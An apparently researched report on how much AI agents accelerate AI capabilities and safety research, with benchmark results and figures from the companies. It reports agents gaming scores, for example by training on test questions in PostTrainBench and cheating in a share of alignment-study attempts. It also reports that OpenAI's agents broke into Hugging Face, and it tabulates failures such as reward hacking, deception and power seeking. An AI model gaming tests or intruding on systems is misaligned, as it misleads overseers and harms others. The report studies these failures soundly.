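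The number of experiments is closer to what researchers care about. In August, OpenAI's experimenters ran more experiments per person than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, even though the company had restricted some of its training that summer. The number rose as use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew. But the company's compute had also grown significantly, and people with more compute can run more experiments without any help from AI. OpenAI's published figures don't separate the two causes or show whether the additional experiments were as informative as earlier ones.

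OpenAI uses an AI classifier to estimate how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. The September figures cover only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish, and they count a task as successful even if someone had to step in. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

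The November update uses a stricter measure, counting only tasks that agents completed on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These rates are not directly comparable to Anthropic's 76%, because Anthropic groups its sessions by how open-ended the problem is, and an open-ended problem doesn't always take a person very long. The companies also use different judges, and their staff may delegate different work.

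Success also depends heavily on the task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 35% at launching training runs, 29% at building environments for training and evaluating models, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. High-level planning is still a very small share of their output. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

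In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. It based the announcement on its own measurements. Its definition allows for human direction but also includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, whereas the success rates OpenAI has highlighted are for tasks of up to eight hours. By October, agents working without help still failed to complete about two-thirds of the longest of those tasks. An intern who needs regular guidance can still be very useful, so the milestone may well be real, but it doesn't mean that someone can hand over several days of research and expect a finished result.

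The November update also includes a survey in which OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If 60% of a team with agents is as good as the whole team without them, each person with agents is worth about 1.7 people without them (1/0.6).

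The 1.7 figure is in terms of headcount, so by Greenblatt's reasoning the equivalent increase in working speed would be lower. But some respondents may have imagined falling back on older agents instead of having none, in which case the total benefit of agents is larger. The answers are guesses, but the gains they suggest are far smaller than the growth in use and close to Greenblatt's estimates for Anthropic earlier in the year.

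### Epoch AI's study of Codex

Outsiders can check some of this work because much of the code for Codex is public. Epoch AI studied 7,524 pull requests merged into the Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026. It focused on 41 core contributors and tried to find out how often they produced more in a day than anyone could without AI.

Three AI models from different companies each read a description of every pull request and a sample of its code, then estimated how many hours an experienced engineer familiar with the codebase would need to make the same change without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate and divided those hours evenly among the days contributors worked on the change. It then added up the hours for each contributor-day, meaning one person's work on one calendar day.

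| Quarter | Contributor-days | 12 hours or more of estimated work | 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Over the year, the share of days with at least 24 hours of estimated work rose from 2% to 8%. The 2% represents only two days, but the next two quarters had even lower shares and many more days, so an unusually low starting figure doesn't explain the rise. Most of the rise came in 2026, when Anthropic's code output also began to grow faster.

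Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time AI saved. Suppose an engineer spends eight hours with an agent on a change that would take 30 hours by hand. The apparent saving is 22 hours, but without the agent she might have built a simpler version in ten hours. In that case, AI saved her two hours and gave her some extra features, which may be worth a lot or almost nothing.

The estimates are also rough. The three models mostly ranked the changes similarly by size, but for the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. An error of that size could easily move a day across the 24-hour line. Epoch AI based its approach on a method that METR (2026) had tested by comparing an AI judge's estimates with people's. On average, the judge's estimates were within a factor of two to three of people's, but METR had only 34 samples. METR also gave its judge full transcripts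 of the work, while Epoch AI gave its models mainly the finished code, so METR's test doesn't establish how accurate Epoch AI's estimates are.

Epoch AI's study is more useful as evidence of a trend, provided that the models' errors stayed about the same over time, which they may not have. If agents began to write longer or more elaborate code to do the same thing, the estimated hours would rise without any increase in value. The study covers people who build a software product, not people who run AI experiments. It counts only work in one public repository, so a contributor who seems to have done little on a given day may have been working elsewhere.

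### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has published nothing as detailed. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI now generates three-quarters of Google's new code, which developers then review. The share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025. This figure covers all of Google, most of which doesn't do AI research, and it has the same limitation as Anthropic's 80%. Google also said that agents and developers together completed one complex code migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier. Migrations are repetitive and easy to check, so agents should help with them more than with most other work.

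Google's internal records of agent use may be harder to interpret than OpenAI's. According to The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*, Google ranks teams by how much they use its coding tool, and co-founder Sergey Brin required every engineer working on Gemini, the company's main family of models, to use agents for complex tasks. The ranking gives employees a reason to use agents even when the agents don't help.

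DeepMind's leaders have described how AI affects their research only in general terms. *Indians involved in solving world's toughest problems* (Abrar, 2026) reports a senior director's account that teams use agents to find gaps in Gemini's abilities, curate data and verify improvements. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* reports that in late November the chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said models are being developed faster because AI systems help build their successors. Neither article includes a measurement of how much faster the research has become.

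### How far to trust the companies' figures

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell coding agents, so they benefit if customers believe agents make skilled people much more productive. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's June figures were unaudited and came out days after the company filed to go public. OpenAI reused its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in an essay about why businesses would find more work worth paying for.

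However, a company that reports very fast progress also invites regulation. Anthropic has some further reason to understate the effect in its risk reports, because its own safety policy has a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" in research. Both companies have also published facts that make their products look worse, such as the 25% success rate on code for serving models, and both warn against treating output as progress.

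The simple counts are probably accurate. A company about to sell shares would be taking a risk if it invented the number of lines its engineers merge, and Epoch AI used public code to find a similar rise in output at OpenAI. The companies have more freedom in choosing which figures to publish, what to compare them with and how their AI judges define success. Outsiders can't get most of this information elsewhere, so it is still worth using, though it is more reliable on the direction of change than on its size.

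An outside reviewer with access to a company's data can produce better evidence. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's records and interviewing its staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR takes no payment for this work, although AI companies give it free access to models.

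The assessment also shows that different kinds of evidence can give very different results. In informal polls on the company's internal chat, staff using Anthropic's best unreleased model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says this was double the figure they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

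Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the cuts mean that the public has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

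### Records of safety teams

None of these published records gives a separate productivity gain for safety researchers, though Anthropic has at least some of the data needed for a comparison. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the Anthropic data it saw, which includes surveys of AI uplift by team and counts of code and pull requests for some research teams. The public version of METR's assessment doesn't show whether safety teams reported smaller gains than others.

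OpenAI reports that the time its staff spent on safety and alignment, measured in documented workweeks, grew by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. The growth came from new hires and from researchers who moved from other work, and it sped up after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Because workweeks measure only human effort, this increase is not evidence about whether agents made each safety researcher more productive.

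OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind its two latest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had come from. Safety and post-training researchers credited people with all of these ideas, although AI had helped to carry them out. Pretraining researchers said they had developed some solutions together with Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Since much post-training work also makes models more capable, the difference may have more to do with pretraining than with whether the research is on capabilities or safety.

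## How well AI agents do capabilities research on their own

Surveys and usage records describe people working with agents. Other studies give an agent a research task to do alone and compare its result with what human experts achieve. Agents now beat experts on some tasks that come with a goal and a way to measure progress, but they have done much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer.

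### Tasks with a fixed goal

Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

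The 52-fold speed-up depends heavily on how slow the code was to begin with, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster. Suppose the original code takes 520 seconds and Claude gets it down to 10. If an engineer had already cut the time to 20 seconds, the same final code would count as only a twofold speed-up. AI companies have strong reasons to remove waste from their real training code, so an agent probably has much less left to find there. Real training runs also use many machines at once, which creates problems that a small test doesn't have.

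Anthropic says not to focus on the absolute multiple. The test is more useful for comparing models with each other, or with a person, on the same starting code. But the human figure is what someone can reach in a working day, and a person with a month might get much further.

Post-training is a harder task with a fixed goal. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a small language model that had only been pretrained, a benchmark to improve it on, internet access, and ten hours on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI work. The agents had to find their own training data and write their own code. Pairing four models with seven benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, coding and health advice, made 28 tasks.

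The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average score of 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5% before any post-training, and their developers' own post-trained versions scored 51.1%. A later version of *PostTrainBench* raises the best agent's score to 27.9%. Some of the improvement was easy to get, because base models often give correct answers in the wrong format. Showing them a few worked examples, without any training, raised their average to 18.1%.

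The comparison with the developers' versions is uneven. Developers use thousands of hours of chip time on post-training, but they want a model that is good at many things, while each agent had to improve only one score. Agents sometimes beat the developers' versions on narrow targets. One agent, running on GPT-5.1 Codex Max, trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, compared with 67% for Google's own post-trained version. The agents used existing methods. Nearly all of them trained the model on example answers and then spent their time adjusting the data and settings, and many stopped long before their ten hours were up.

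Some agents also raised their scores by breaking the rules, such as by training on the test questions. Rank and colleagues used an AI judge to look for this and gave any run it caught the score of the untrained model. The judge flagged Opus 4.6, the top scorer, 12 times in 84 runs. It never flagged Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second, so a high score doesn't have to come with more cheating, but anyone who asks an agent to improve a score still has to check how the agent did it.

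All of these agents ran on models from early 2026 or earlier, and scores were rising quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, less than half of what Opus 4.6 scored about six months later.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's next-step test comes closer to measuring judgement. It uses sessions from early 2026 on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. A Claude judge preferred the best model's suggested next step 64% of the time when the researcher had taken a detour, but the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time when the researcher's move had been strong.

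The choice of moments explains much of the 64%. If a researcher makes a good move 90% of the time, a model makes one only 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the model will still have the better move in 60% of the cases where the researcher made a mistake. In the other cases it can only tie or lose. A much weaker decision-maker can therefore win most of the comparisons in a sample like this.

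The two results can be combined to estimate how the model would do over a whole session. If a share *d* of the researcher's moves are detours and the rest are strong, the model has the better suggestion in

0.64 × *d* + 0.20 × (1 − *d*)

of cases. If one move in ten is a detour, that comes to about 24%. The model would win more than half of the comparisons only if more than two-thirds of the researcher's moves were detours. This is a rough calculation, since many real moves are neither detours nor especially strong, and Anthropic doesn't say how common each type is.

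The rise from 51% to 64% between November 2025 and April 2026 is better evidence, because every model was tested on the same moments. But nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to compare the known results of the researcher's approach with a guess at what the model's suggestion would have achieved.

### Designing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests models' "research taste", which means picking good problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. The test fixes the problem and measures the other two skills. The model describes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent runs it and reports back, and the model decides what to try next. Every model works with the same coding agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in coding ability shouldn't affect the scores. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100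 and last up to 120 hours.

The eight tasks are secret, to keep solutions off the internet, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar one that they had left out. The task is to select the best training text from a pool of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. Each language counts equally towards the score, although the pool has over a hundred times as much Chinese as Zulu. Whoever attempts the task has to decide how strictly to filter the pages and whether to repeat the Zulu text, and testing each idea takes computing time.

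Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each task, with the same budget and coding agent as the models but without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best human attempt at each task became the standard for comparison:

compute multiplier = compute the expert needed to reach a score ÷ compute the model needed to reach the same score.

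If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, on a scale where 0 is a deliberately weak solution and 1 is the best expert's result.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Confidence interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
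| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best experts and cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. Since GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months (confidence interval 1.7 to 5 months), compared with every 14 months before that. The faster trend covers only about three doublings so far, but it persisted when Jaffe and Sherburn varied their method.

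Final scores have grown much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no clear acceleration, and Opus 5.5 finished only 14% above the best experts. Both results can be true because progress on tasks like these slows as the easy improvements run out. An expert may gain very little in the last 20 hours of an attempt, so a slightly better model can pass the expert's final score early. Opus 5.5 would therefore save a lot of compute for someone who wants an expert-level result, but it would be less useful to someone who wants a much better one.

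Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, let agents keep their memory and files from one task to the next. On average across five agents, this put them 24 points ahead of a fresh start, on a 100-point scale, after a quarter of the allotted time. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. The tasks were half-hour problems, such as forecasting electricity use, so the result may not apply to longer research. But it gives little reason to think that experience alone would let current agents achieve more than they can from a fresh start.

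Jaffe and Sherburn also checked for original ideas by having an AI model compare 540 of the models' final submissions with published research. It found none with a component that was new to the literature. Most of the better submissions combined known techniques. The experts' submissions contained no new components either, so the models did no worse than people in this respect. Forty hours of computing on a problem with a clear score may not require new ideas.

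The best experts were more careful about random variation than Claude Fable 5.1. They first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

A more serious limitation is that the tasks come with a fast, reliable score, which real research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn retested Claude Opus 5 on four tasks with the scoring method hidden, and its compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the comparison disadvantages the model because the experts could see their scores. In almost every run, the model built its own test, as a human researcher would. Still, the result suggests that much of the models' advantage depends on being given the scoring method.

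Most of the topics Jaffe and Sherburn list are capabilities research, such as choosing training data and pretraining language models. They also mention aligning models against adversarial prompts, which is safety research, and their overall figure combines the two.

### Two open-ended questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents work on research questions without a score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and asked an agent to write a paper answering each one. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a type of model that makes predictions from tables no longer resembles the data it started with. Both questions are closer to safety research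 than to capabilities research by the definitions used here, but the problems the agents ran into were general ones.

Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for its own thinking and writing, and separate credit for computing. Members of the teams that wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers as they would for a conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got 2 (reject) and the paper on shifting data got 1 (strong reject).

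The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken computing environments and needed human help with only one technical fault, a bug in the software that ran them. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first ideas were also good, and resembled those the human researchers started with.

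The agents tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them too quickly when they ran into difficulty. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours and, with most of its time left, began writing a paper arguing that what it had been asked to find did not exist. One of the reviewers, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

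The agents could also send drafts to AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults that the human experts found later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, where a human researcher might have started again. They finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results to make the papers look better.

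Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own answers, so they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon, which could have affected the study's design. They took some precautions, such as surveying collaborators in advance and publishing the reviews. They also repeated the data question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex software. That agent used a real dataset instead of artificial ones, but it made most of the same mistakes and used up its whole budget in about two days.

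Newer models have done much better on *TasteVal*, but higher scores don't rule out the failures seen in the case studies. Opus 4.8, the model used for both rejected papers, had already matched the best experts' final scores on *TasteVal*. It could design good experiments when it had a score to improve, but could still fail when it had to decide what evidence would settle a question. Similarly, Opus 5's multiplier on *TasteVal* was 1.29, slightly above the best experts', but in July 2026 Anthropic judged that it was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers.

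Other evidence suggests the weakness is shrinking. OpenAI's pretraining researchers said Codex had helped them develop some of the ideas behind the company's latest models, though they were working alongside it. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are also considerably stronger than the models Kirgis and colleagues used, and would probably do better on open-ended questions. A proper test would need new unpublished papers, because the personas paper is now public and an agent could look up its findings. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run similar studies with newer models. They couldn't include Claude Fable 5 in the first study because Anthropic had restricted the model's help with frontier AI development.

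### What a researcher gains from such an agent

None of these tests measures how well a researcher and an agent work together. The experts in *TasteVal* couldn't ask an AI for ideas, and the agents in the case studies had almost no guidance. These results are therefore only indirect evidence of how much agents help researchers.

In open-ended work, a person may be able to fix the agents' worst mistakes with little effort. Someone who checked on the personas agent after five hours could have sent it back to the methods it had skipped. The AI reviewers had already listed most of the problems, but the agents couldn't tell which ones were fatal. An expert could point those out in a short conversation and leave the agent to run the experiments. If so, an agent that fails when working alone could still save a researcher weeks.

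Advice from an agent is harder to use well. Going by Anthropic's next-step test, a researcher who always followed a model's suggestions would give up many good steps of her own. She benefits only if she can tell which suggestions are better than her own plan, which may be hardest when she is already off track.

When a task has a clear score, a person has less to add while the agent works. An attempt by Opus 5.5 costs so little that it may make more sense to run several and check the best one than to steer one closely. The researcher's time then goes into defining the score and checking that the agent hasn't gamed it and that the improvement isn't due to chance.

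An agent that can only improve a predefined score can save a researcher no more than the time she would spend on that work, however good the agent becomes. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, four of which go into improving such a score. If an agent takes over that part and she spends half a week setting it up and checking the result, the project takes 6.5 weeks of her time, which makes her about 1.5 times as fast. Even if the agent needed no attention, she would be only about 1.7 times as fast (10/6). To gain more, she would need agents that can also frame questions and judge evidence, or she would have to turn more of her work into tasks with a score, which is easier in some kinds of research than in others.

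## How well AI agents do safety research on their own

Anthropic has turned two safety problems into scored tasks, and its agents outscored human researchers on both, though they had many more attempts. The April 2026 problem was how a weak model can train a stronger one, and the August problem was how to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models. Agents have done much worse on safety questions that have no automatic score.

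AI companies have wanted agents like these for years. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, OpenAI's Superalignment team set out in 2023 to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, because people won't be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Jan Leike, who co-led that team, now leads alignment research at Anthropic and co-wrote the April study.

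### Weak teachers and strong students

In weak-to-strong supervision, a stronger model is trained on a weaker model's answers. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are. Its answers contain mistakes, but the strong model's existing capabilities may let it infer the intended task instead of copying those mistakes.

Researchers measure success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

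PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's best possible score − teacher's score).

The student's best possible score is the one it reaches after training on correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80%. If the student gets 65% after learning from the teacher, it has recovered 5 of the 20 points, so the PGR is 0.25. The PGR would be 0 if the student only matched the teacher's 60%, and 1 if it reached 80%.

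Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The models had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, or 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. In the example above, that increase in PGR would take the student from 64.6% to 79.4%.

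Each agent worked separately but could read the others' findings and code. Each started with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these directions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR almost three times the researchers' 0.23. Giving the agents a fixed workflow also made the results worse. Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all the examples at half the learning rate, and scored 0.68.

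The comparison favours the agents in several ways. The researchers were tuning existing methods to set a baseline, while the agents could invent new ones. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit any number of attempts for scoring, which let them pick out lucky runs, so 0.97 is probably too high.

A better test of the agents' methods is whether they work on other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code, about double the best result from human-tuned methods. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student model worse on code.

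Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. The method had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, but on Sonnet 4 it raised the score by only half a point, which could easily be chance. It uses the student's preference between the two replies to correct the teacher's mistakes, and the version of Sonnet they started from showed only weak preferences when it had to answer with a single letter. They suspect a better way of eliciting those preferences, such as having the model reason first, would have helped.

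The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* says the results vanished in production. One failed attempt with one method doesn't show that the agents' ideas can't work on large models. But Anthropic itself says that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with, and the mixed results on code suggest the same.

### Ten alignment failures

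The August study guarded against this by scoring each method on several benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned teams of five agents to ten alignment failures, one at a time. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to improve small models with two to seven billion parameters.

An agent starts by reading a survey of earlier research, compiled by other agents, and the results its teammates have posted. It chooses a method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results from that method. It then trains the small model for about half an hour on one chip, receives a score and tries again. A team continues until its scores stop rising, for up to 48 hours. The agents may not use training data written by Claude or any other stronger model, so they can't have the small model copy Claude's behaviour.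 They also may not train the small model on the benchmarks.

For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

gap closed = (score after training − score before training) ÷ (perfect score − score before training).

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half of the gap to 100%. Each failure has three to five benchmarks, and the overall score is the geometric mean of their results (the nth root of the product of n results). Results of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 give 0.43, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5. A method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved gets an overall score of zero, however much it improves the others.

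Safety training can make a model less useful, for instance by making it refuse harmless requests. Chen and colleagues therefore tested every trained model on college-level knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. They disqualified a method if the model's confidence interval on any of these tests fell entirely below the original model's. This rule catches large losses but not small ones. If the interval extends three points either way, a method that lowers a score from 60% to 58% would pass.

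The first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* shows how much of the gap the agents' best method closed for each failure.

| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
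| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an unnecessary advantage | 41% |
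| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

A lot of bad behaviour remained. For sycophancy, the best method closed only about a quarter of the gap. The percentages don't show which failures are easiest to fix in general, because each one depends on its own benchmarks and on the model the agents were training.

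The methods also worked outside the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. For each failure, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. They then tested the models with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The trained models did better than the originals on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The improvements also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods did not generalise this way, so the variety of benchmarks probably matters a lot.

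The larger model was 4.7 times the size of the smaller one but still small, at 14 billion parameters. However, in a separate test, two groups of 12 agents worked for a week on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters and reduced all ten failures together, as measured by Petri.

The current version of the paper is more cautious than the first. It drops "reliably" from the title and describes the methods as "largely preserving" general ability, rather than preserving it. Both changes fit the evidence better, since the capability check covers only three areas and allows small losses. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of the agents' attempts, and none of those attempts produced a method they reported as the best.

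Most of the agents' ideas came from published research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one known technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Without a literature survey, agents working on sycophancy closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%, though this compares a single run of each kind. The agents seem to be good at choosing, combining and adjusting existing methods. This work is useful and takes up much of a human researcher's time too.

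### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people for seven of the ten failures. The participants had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to devise a method and could use AI to find papers and write up the idea, but the idea had to be their own. The research team then implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

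The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while six human researchers closed an average of 20%.

But the 85% is for the best of more than 150 attempts in each run, while the 20% is an average of single attempts. Two of the six human ideas closed 68% and 51% of the gap, so the other four must have scored roughly zero, since (68 + 51)/6 is about 20. The agents' best attempt in the run shown in the table closed 82%, 14 points more than the best human idea. The agents also led the best human idea by 14 points on sycophancy (26% to 12%) and by 57 points on jailbreaks (67% to 10%).

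The human researchers also couldn't see their results and try again. This is a severe handicap under the scoring rule, because a promising idea scores zero if it leaves one benchmark unimproved or fails the capability check. An agent would see which test went wrong and could fix the problem in its next attempt. On three of the seven failures, no human idea passed the capability check with a score above zero. Some of those ideas might have done well with a few hours of testing.

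Picking the best of many attempts also inflates the agents' scores. If chance typically moves a score by three points, the best of 150 equally good methods will score about eight points too high. That could explain part of the agents' lead on deception, but not their 57-point lead on jailbreaks.

Chen and colleagues see this as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. They don't treat it as a direct comparison between agents and people. They also tested whether the human ideas could help the agents. Thirty runs that began with a human idea did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups had read the same published research, so the result shows only that these particular suggestions added little to what was already in the literature, not that human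 ideas are useless to agents.

Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. The $4 doesn't include the cost of the chips that trained the small models. In the April experiment, the total of about $18,000 covered both the agents and the chips, and came to $22 per agent-hour.

Cost per result is more informative than cost per hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus around 75 hours of chip time for 150 training runs. A person who used all eight hours would cost $1,200, so a whole search by a team of agents costs about as much as one untested idea from one researcher. The two sides' costs were closer in April, when the researchers' week would have cost $16,800 at $150 an hour. That is not far below the agents' bill, though the agents got a much better result for the money. None of these figures includes the time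 people spent preparing the benchmarks and the software around the agents.

### Training a stronger Claude model

To keep new AI systems safe, agents will have to improve models at least as capable as themselves. Chen and colleagues tried this by having Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic gives its released models. Sonnet 5 scores slightly lower than Opus 4.8 on Epoch AI's index of general ability (156 against 158).

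The agent had to reduce all ten failures together, because fixing one can make another worse. It could change only the training data, not the training method. Chen and colleagues rejected any solution that made the model refuse harmless requests more often or become more aware that it was being tested.

In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used around 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72%. This result is more encouraging than the April attempt on Sonnet 4 because the improvement was large and the model was close to one that Anthropic sells.

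However, the agent was working directly to improve its Petri score, and the final comparison used the same kind of audit. A fairer comparison would use a test the agent had not been optimizing for. Anthropic calls the agent's solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual training procedure, but that procedure has to cover much more than these ten failures. It is also unknown whether the improvement would last through the extensive reinforcement learning used to make models better at other tasks.

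### Tests outside Anthropic

The two studies share some researchers, and Anthropic sells the models that performed well in them. The code for both studies is public, but no outside group appears to have published a replication of either. Other researchers have tested agents on different kinds of safety work, with weaker results.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The agents used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which match recognisable concepts. For each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filings, an agent had to find the best match among 131,072 features. It could write test sentences, such as sentences in Portuguese and English sentences about Portuguese, and see which features responded.

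| Measure, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Best agent | Expert's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Feature responds to the concept and not to similar texts | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Strengthening the feature makes the model write about the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |

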